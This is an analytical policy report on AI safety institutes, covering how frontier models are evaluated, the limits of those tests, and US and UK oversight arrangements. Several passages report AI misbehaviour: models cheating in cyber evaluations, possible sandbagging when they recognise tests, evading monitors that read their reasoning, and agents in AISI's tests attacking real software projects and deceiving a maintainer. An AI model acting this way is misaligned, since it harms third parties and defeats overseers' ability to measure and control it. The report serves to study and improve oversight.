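Most of the tasks METR used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Models were already becoming too capable for these tasks, and a test that is too easy can't measure further progress.

METR can still fit its curve when a model completes nearly every task, but the answer then depends heavily on the curve's shape. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model completes 90% of them. METR's formula puts the model's time horizon at

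h = 8 × 9^(1/b)

That is 72 hours if the steepness *b* is 1, and about 35 hours if it is 1.5. Testers estimate *b* from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, so they have little data for the estimate when a model rarely fails.

METR responded by building longer tasks and adding some that software can't mark. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models did worse on work that takes judgement, though they were improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

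Tests that include only checkable tasks would overstate how well models do research as a whole. The failed evaluations also show that institutes needing new tests every few months can't yet have a model design them.

### Later tools and longer runs

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and the error can grow after publication as other people build better tools for the model. AISI's staff spent two weeks raising one model's hacking score, but criminals can spend much longer improving a model's performance.

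In a study with the security firm Irregular, the AI Security Institute found that models solved more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text. A finding that a model "cannot" complete an attack means only that it didn't complete the attack with the tools and budget it was given.

Testers can check for this by running the same tasks at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit and should report that. They can also retest older models whenever their testing tools improve. Retesting is most worthwhile for open-weight models, since attackers can keep using and adapting them for years.

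Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. For example, a model might find the answer in a file that the testers forgot to protect and score the same as one that broke into the network. Counting this as a success overstates the model's skill at the intended task, though the ability to find unprotected files would also be useful to an intruder.

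The usual remedy is to read the transcripts, but an agent that works for hours produces far more text than people want to read. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate, and check their interpretation against the record.

### The version tested and the version released

Companies often keep training a model while outsiders test it. In November 2025, AISI published alignment tests on "a pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a copy from one point in its development. Alignment tests look for behaviour that a model's developer or user did not intend. Tests on a snapshot understate the released model's abilities if the company then trains it to use tools better, and overstate the risk if the company trains it to refuse more dangerous requests.

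Other differences are deliberate, as when AISI switches off a model's safeguards. This is reasonable if readers know about it, but headlines about what a model "can do" rarely specify which version was tested.

Users can change an open-weight model after it has been tested. In October 2026 AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard was effective and selective, but AISI found that it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. A test of the original model could therefore understate the danger of the version an attacker would use.

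An institute can repeat some of its tests on the launch version, but a small sample will reveal only large changes. It therefore helps if the company also tells testers what it changed.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Tests are often recognizable because the network has no real users, the files are suspiciously tidy, and the instructions resemble published evaluations. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform to see what the agent could work out. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

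That experiment showed that an agent can find the clues, but not that they would change its behavior. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, recorded more signs that the model was aware it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed as a limitation that this awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the result in different ways, depending on what the test measures. In a test of behaviour, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use and so seem safer than it is. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do badly, which testers call "sandbagging", and seem less capable than it is. It may also do something harmful because it takes the whole situation for fiction, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

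In 2025, METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, the working text the model produces before it answers or acts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that METR's results weren't misleading. That check depends on the company answering fully and honestly.

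Reading a model's reasoning works only if the text reflects what the model is going to do. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, judging by AISI's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers have some alternatives, since AISI has tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", an exercise in which investigators look for a problem that others have planted.

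Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or merely better at those benchmarks. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An auditor who checks a company's safety claims against a poor measure could confirm them even if the models are unsafe.

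### Risks before a model is released

A test shortly before launch comes too late to catch dangers that can arise while a company is using the model internally. This mattered less when new models mostly answered questions. Companies now use their best models as agents in their own research, with access to code and computers, sometimes long before customers can buy them. On 15 July 2026, the date covered by Anthropic's August risk report, the company's most capable model was an unreleased one, "Model 2", which it thought slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

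In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks were now appearing during development. An institute that tests only finished models will underestimate the total risk, because some of it occurs before testing begins. AISI proposed working with companies on better practices, which might later inform formal standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

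Much of the public evidence on internal risks comes from METR, which is not a government body. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside the company's control.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic had since given six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

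Anthropic had no veto, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But the redactions mean readers have to take more on trust, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

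The assessments were also late. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated research. It published this 113 days after 15 July. That is late for outside confirmation of an early warning, because METR estimates that time horizons double in 3.6 months, slightly less than the delay.

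### METR's disagreement with Anthropic's evidence

METR had already reviewed the same report's section on misalignment, here meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

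METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on their safeguards and alignment training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long a low risk estimate stays valid depends on the reason for it. Good safeguards might keep working for several generations of models, although they need regular testing. Limited ability is likely to protect for a much shorter time. If a model is safe because it can't yet carry out a long, secret plan, assessors need to review the estimate with every release, using methods that would detect whether that has changed.

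The review was, by its own description, relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It began before the new arrangement for embedded staff, so the reviewers couldn't look through the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in the spring and covering Claude Opus 4.6, was milder. It found that the evidence was generally presented clearly, though more analysis would help in some places. The two reviews cover different reports and models, so they don't prove that Anthropic's work got worse. More capable models also need stronger evidence, because an inability to misbehave explains less and less of their good behaviour.

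### An accident during AISI's own tests

AISI's most serious known mistake came from its own outdated risk assessment. In July 2026 it was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in ten of those runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol.

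The worst attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project, partly by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI's staff had judged that giving earlier models open internet access was an acceptable risk and, in AISI's words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". When AISI published its trends report in December 2025, the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That was true, but within eight months it was no longer a reliable guide to how models would behave.

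A fault in the test contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI couldn't be certain how far the agents believed the situation was fictional, so the incident is good evidence that such behaviour is possible but doesn't reliably show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

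The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the tests as they ran. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, warned that detecting such activity afterwards would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

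AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reported that it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests, and could now resume most evaluation activity. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The pause was sensible, but it left a gap of about nine weeks in AISI's knowledge of the most dangerous cyber abilities. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by about half in nine weeks. In that period, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in other ways, and reported on 28 September that, in simulations, the model made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI didn't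 publish its Zero Energy result for the model until December. It is unclear how much of that delay the pause caused, since the network took months to build.

A week before AISI resumed most of its work, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it, so AISI lost early access to the models just as it was getting its test environment back. An institute that expects to reassess risk at every release needs a fallback for periods when it cannot test, perhaps an agreement for a partner abroad to run urgent tests.

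The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

These precautions can make a test less accurate. An agent without the open internet may fail because it can't download a tool or look up a recent software flaw, as a criminal's agent could. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep its networks realistic. If they don't, safer tests will tend to understate what models can do.

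### Money, staff and computing power

When Ian Hogarth began leading the British taskforce in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical staff. That team and the EU's unit of 36 are small for following several companies that each release a few important models a year. Both teams also write guidance, advise ministers and repair their own security.

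Running the tests is often cheap. Twelve successful attacks on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost of about $168 each, come to roughly $2,000. Ten times as much computing would cost about $20,000. Harder evaluations will cost more, especially if an institute trains a model further on its own machines, but people's time is usually more expensive.

Comparing AI models with people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, that is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million. The estimate implies a rate of at least $300 an hour and excludes the cost of designing the tasks.

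One such exercise would cost a tenth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget, but only about an eightieth of AISI's, going by the Associated Press estimate. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, tasks would have to be ten times as long a year later to be equally demanding. At the same hourly cost, the exercise would then use up CAISI's entire annual budget. Rather than pay that, testers would use fewer tasks or estimate the completion times, as METR already does for many of its longest tasks, and accept a less certain result.

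Headline budgets also overstate what institutes spend on testing. AISI supports research into making AI systems safe, for example through the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Partner contributions had brought the project's total funding to £27 million. This research may be worth funding, but it doesn't help ministers get quicker answers about new models.

In guidance relayed by AISI, the French institute recommends that institutes with little money begin with light tests and go deeper only where the results are worrying. This works well for abilities that show up early. It is riskier for tasks at which a model rarely succeeds, because a light test will probably miss the successes and the institute will never run the longer test. More money doesn't prevent every problem, since AISI is well funded by the standards of government testers and still had the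 accident in July.

### Why success proves more than failure

A model that breaks into a network without cheating has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound. The result supports predictions about similar tasks, but it is less clear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A score also does not show how much better one model is than another, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues.

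Failure is weaker evidence, even with perfect elicitation. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate per attempt that testers can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows what that would mean for an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
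|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

Even if a hundred attempts all fail in testing, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts might still be almost certain to succeed. Institutes run their longest simulated attacks only ten or twelve times per model. The last column gives the worst case. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't show that.

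The formula also assumes that the testers' tools were good and that the model wasn't holding back.

Testers can still make a reasonable case that a model lacks an ability if it fails at something much easier. A model that can't read a simple program won't find a new flaw in a hospital's software, so testers don't need to simulate the whole attack. In 2024 AISI published a template showing how a developer might use this kind of argument to establish that a system can't mount cyber-attacks. The best models now complete such attacks in AISI's own tests, so the argument no longer works for them. It may still work for smaller models, and for dangers where even the best models fail at an early step.

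## How test results lead to decisions

An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a new model usually can't order anyone to act. It can tell the company, the public or a minister, but someone else decides what to do, so the institute usually relies on persuasion. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, ten days after President Trump signed an order that described early government access as voluntary. Critics saw the start of a licensing system with secret rules, while the administration said companies still made their own decisions.

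### Routes from a finding to an action

| Route | Who decides | Speed | Binding? | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice to the developer | The company | A day to several weeks | No | Hardly anyone else knows about it |
| Public warning | The institute, if its government allows it | Days to weeks | No | Anyone who can read the evidence |
| Advice to ministers | Ministers | Days to months | No | Legislators, if they hear of it |
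| Technical standard | A standards body | Months to years | Only if a law or contract requires it | Anyone, during public comment |
| Condition on release | The company, at the government's request | Days | Not formally | Unclear, since there may be no formal decision |
| Enforcement | A regulator or department with legal powers | Days under US export controls, probably months under the EU's AI Act | Yes | The company, in court, but with limits in the US |

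A private report to the developer works best when the finding is a fault that engineers can repair. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

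AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software or retrained its filters in response to some of them. Anthropic wrote in the same month that after government testers found a universal jailbreak, it restructured part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique.

These accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise the reports they ignored. Telling a company privately is also less useful when testers find a dangerous ability rather than a fault. Engineers can fix a faulty filter in a day, but if testers report that a model can break into a well-defended network, the company may have to choose between selling the model and withholding it.

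A public warning reaches the people who might be attacked. Examples include the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 and the National Cyber Security Centre's advice after the Zero Energy tests. The developer does not have to act on such a warning, and criminals can learn from it which model to try.

Officials advise ministers in private, so outsiders can rarely trace a decision back to a test. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, traces Trump's June executive order to Anthropic's April announcement of how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order came quickly, eight weeks after the announcement, but the announcement was made by the company that built the model rather than by a government tester.

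Standards take the longest. AISI meant its October 2026 proposals on frontier development to inform best practice, not to set requirements. But voluntary standards can gain force later, when a customer writes one into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 2027, and companies will probably release several more models before the final version appears.

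### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of the same model that Anthropic sold to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. It presumably did so because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, and an online service can't easily check every customer's nationality.

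The company restored access on 1 July, 19 days later. Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

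A legislature could not have acted this quickly. GPT-5.6's restricted period lasted 12 days, so whatever officials learned about the model in June was still useful in July. If the danger was real, the delay also gave the first partners some time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Outsiders can't judge whether the danger was real, because the government gave only general reasons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published the day GPT-5.6 launched, argued that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. It added that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, made a similar complaint to Politico. In remarks relayed by PYMNTS, he described an "opaque,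 almost vibes-based system" and said that because officials had dismissed the risks earlier, they had failed to prepare or to hire the experts they needed.

Going to court is difficult in these cases. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so a company would have to rely on narrower grounds, such as a breach of its constitutional rights. It would also lose sales while the case was pending. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, which settled the matter quickly but left the next company without a ruling on the limits of the government's power.

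### The framework and the lawsuit

Officials finished the June order's voluntary framework on time, and one of them confirmed to CBS News in August that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the administration did not plan to publish it, so only selected companies would know the details.

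People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models. One practical reason to exclude them is that American officials can't make a Chinese developer wait. But the exclusion means the framework can give defenders extra time only until open-weight models catch up.

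Companies also wanted to know who would get new models early. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organisations would count as "trusted partners", or whether foreign governments could qualify. A month later, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership was highly sought after in corporate America, even though companies did not understand the programme.

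Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The group filed a request in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

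In September Protect Democracy and the government agreed on a narrower search. Protect Democracy wanted the framework, the list of trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had launched in July to work with industry to find and fix software weaknesses. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

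The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had sent the government.

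The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials therefore seem to have been approving companies' customers before they had written the rules for doing so.

The government argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on exemptions for cybersecurity information, commercial secrets and internal deliberation. The deliberation exemption is the least convincing for a finished framework, because American courts have generally been unwilling to let agencies hide rules they are already applying. But a valid national security claim would be enough on its own to justify withholding it. Parts of the document could plausibly help an attacker, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to believe that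 all seven pages would, yet the government said it could not release even an edited version.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in early November, and there was no public sign of one by early December. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the court in this case can only order the government to hand over documents, not reverse a decision about a particular model.

### Is this licensing?

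The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls make this argument convincing, because although a company may legally decline to show its model to the government, every company has known since June that declining could lead to such controls.

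Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, repeated the charge in October in *The Many Open Questions*, so the two articles are not independent support for it. But groups with quite different politics agree with much of his argument. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, also described a de facto licensing system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warned that if the government can hold up a company's revenue, it can extract concessions. These might start with reasonable safety demands and end with demands about what a model may say.

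In July a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But the CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cited anonymous sources who said that companies would need explicit approval for their choice of early partners. The government's later list of records supports the sources on that point, since it refers to partners who had been cleared.

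The administration has a better case for a quick, voluntary process than for its denial. Hackers can act before Congress passes a law, and officials can change a voluntary framework as soon as they see it isn't working. They also cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30 before the order was signed. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from CEI, a group that campaigns against regulation, praised the order for rejecting formal licensing but raised concerns about the government's growing role in choosing trusted partners.

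Companies have also released stronger models since July, so if this is a licensing system, it usually results in approval. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The main economic objection is that even short delays help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in foreign markets. A full 30-day review equals between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead, but the lead would shrink by less than that because a company can keep developing its next model during the review. The company would mostly lose a month of sales, and perhaps some customers who prefer a supplier whose products don't disappear without warning.

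An ordinary licensing law would at least set out what companies had to do and how they could appeal. The American arrangement sets out neither, so it has much of the force of a licence without the protections. That matters more than whether it is called licensing. Someone who thinks the June order was justified could still want the rules published, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

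### Why critics want public rules

When an American agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take public comments, explain its final decision and defend it in court if sued. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects that the June order avoids all of this. The order has officials design the voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The article also points out that officials could not have imposed compulsory permits without a statute. The article appeared days before the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's models off the market.

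Secrecy also favours companies with connections in government. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Just Security noted that one large law firm was already advising clients who wanted to become trusted partners to approach agencies "proactively". A small company might reasonably worry that its rivals would get a new model weeks earlier because they had better lawyers in Washington.

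The Center for American Progress imagines a worse abuse, in which officials give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the list of partners is secret, the public would have trouble finding out if it did.

Public rulemaking takes time, and officials should not have to wait two months for comments while a model is helping people attack hospitals. Under American law, an agency with good cause can issue an urgent rule first and take comments afterwards. This approach would have suited the situation in June 2026, because the government could have restricted the models at once and then published its criteria over the summer for others to criticise. By December, it had had almost six months to publish them.

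Congress could also give the president an explicit but limited emergency power. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review, and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. It sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. A temporary power also suits AI because the evidence behind a restriction quickly goes out of date. If officials had to justify the restriction again after a month, they would have to retest the model.

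### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

In late September Trump announced a second voluntary scheme, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which executives signed at the White House. Under it, companies check their own work more than one another's. 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The report also describes a growing role for company boards in overseeing safety.

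TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes an agreement in which companies promise to use internal controls that keep their technology working as intended and to act promptly when something goes wrong. They also agree to work with outside auditors, who check that the controls and monitoring work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it mentions no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors, and nobody has to publish the findings. Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but didn't say who would sit on it.

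The commitment could cover a danger that the summer's release restrictions mostly missed, because an auditor inside a company can examine models that staff use before launch. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report show that outside evaluators can criticise a company that cooperates with them.

But METR's staff had negotiated unusually good access and the right to publish their analysis. The Joint Commitment doesn't seem to guarantee either. A company could hire an auditor that gets most of its income from that company, ask it a narrow question, and keep the answer private. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter wanted to rule out several of these practices.

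Listed American companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law requires them to be audited and to publish the result. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors. Trump's board could conceivably do something similar for AI, but without a statute it would need the companies' consent.

The voluntary safety commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 set a discouraging precedent. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the companies' later public record was uneven, with particularly little public evidence of work to protect model weights.

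### The case for keeping testers and regulators apart

If voluntary schemes are unreliable, a government could let its safety institute make binding decisions. The Tony Blair Institute argued against giving AISI this power in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper drafted after discussions with companies, academics and campaigners. It recommended that Parliament establish AISI in law as an independent technical body that advises ministers, regulators and the public but doesn't regulate anyone. It warned that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body and its productive relationship with industry.

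AISI's early work gives this argument some support. OpenAI let AISI test unreleased safeguards and read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, which helped testers find faults faster. A company would be much more hesitant to share such material with an official who could fine it for what the material revealed. Its lawyers would want to review every message, and its engineers would stop mentioning problems they only half understood.

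Becoming a regulator would also take an institute's staff away from building new tests, because they would have to write formal decisions, answer appeals and keep evidence to a legal standard. With only a few dozen technical staff, an institute could easily fall behind the models it was regulating. AISI's accident in July 2026 also shows that somebody needs to be able to investigate the testers.

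Companies do not necessarily share less with a body that has power over them. Bank supervisors have wide powers over banks and still see much confidential information, partly because the law protects it and partly because banks have no choice. Companies can be guarded even when they volunteer information, as the EU's AI Office found when it looked into the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

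### The case for binding powers

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the main argument for compulsory review, which is that a voluntary system does nothing about a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a hostile state, or changes its mind. The article acknowledges that AI models are harder to approve than drugs, because a drug has a fixed formula while a model behaves differently after further training or when connected to new tools. But it treats hacking as an exception, because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't, so the government could base a legal threshold on the result.

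If a model breaks into a realistic network without cheating, that is good evidence that it has the ability, and a law could attach duties to any model that does so. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, so a regulator couldn't use the same tests to certify that a model is harmless. The regulator would also have to expect lawsuits over borderline scores, because tests with few tasks have wide margins of error.

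Some powers don't depend on test scores. An official can enforce a duty to report an incident, for example, without first determining how capable the model was. After several AI agents escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

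Any of these powers could belong to a body other than the institute that runs the tests. The Tony Blair Institute thought that Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and that ministers could hold some powers in the meantime. It pointed to the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data who has statutory independence but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner. AISI could similarly pass its findings to existing regulators, though the Tony Blair Institute complained that many of them lacked money and technical expertise. In 2024 the government set aside only £10 million to build their AI skills.

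The EU has put testing and enforcement in one office, which avoids the problem of a regulator who doesn't understand the tester's results. If the office's tests reveal a serious systemic risk, the Commission can ask a company to reduce the danger, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a company that refuses. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Because the law is published, companies know roughly what to expect. It is too early to say whether the office can also win their trust, since it has not yet announced a compulsory test.

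For now, Britain and the US seem better off keeping testing separate from regulation, provided that a regulator with real powers receives the results. An institute that only advises can revise its view of a model every week without changing anyone's legal duties. If each revision were a binding decision, the institute would have to slow down to be fair, losing much of the speed that governments created it to provide.

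### Protection from industry and from politicians

An institute that is independent of regulators can still be influenced by the companies it tests. It needs access to their models, hires from the same small group of experts, and often learns about new methods from them. Staff may come to see problems as the companies do without anyone acting dishonestly. This is more likely at CAISI because it serves, in NIST's description, as industry's main point of contact in government and has a duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

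Giving the institute binding powers would increase the harm it could do if it became too friendly with industry. A tester in that position can mislead the public, and a regulator can also keep new competitors out. According to Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state", an OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company planned to push for compulsory evaluations of advanced models. OpenAI may sincerely think that no single company should decide such matters. Compulsory evaluations would also be easier for OpenAI to afford than for a company with 20 employees.

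Politicians have so far changed the institutes more than companies have. The Trump administration changed CAISI's name and emphasis simply by announcing the change, and reportedly told the centre to stop publishing on leading models. Congress could have made such changes harder by establishing the American institute in law. Committees in both houses approved bills to do so in 2024, and more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to pass legislation before the end of the year, but neither bill passed.

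A statute could list the institute's duties, give its director a fixed term, and require it to publish its results unless it could justify withholding them. The commerce secretary then couldn't drop a duty just by changing a web page. But a statute wouldn't guarantee money or good staff, and a president could still appoint a director who had little interest in the work. A badly drafted statute could also limit the institute to the dangers that worried legislators when they wrote it.

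Britain has moved further from the Tony Blair Institute's advice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another British body, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper cited this as a mistake to avoid with AISI. In July 2026, ministers instead moved AISI into the Cabinet Office. The move probably helps AISI get urgent findings to the prime minister, but it also makes it easier for a future prime minister to redirect or silence AISI.

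Independent advice is harder to ignore when the recipient has to answer it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't change the rules for airlines. But when it sends the transport secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. A minister who received a warning from an AI safety institute could have the same duty. Companies release new models every two or three months, so 90 days would be too long, but a legislature could set the deadline at ten days.

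## How laws can be written so that they can be updated

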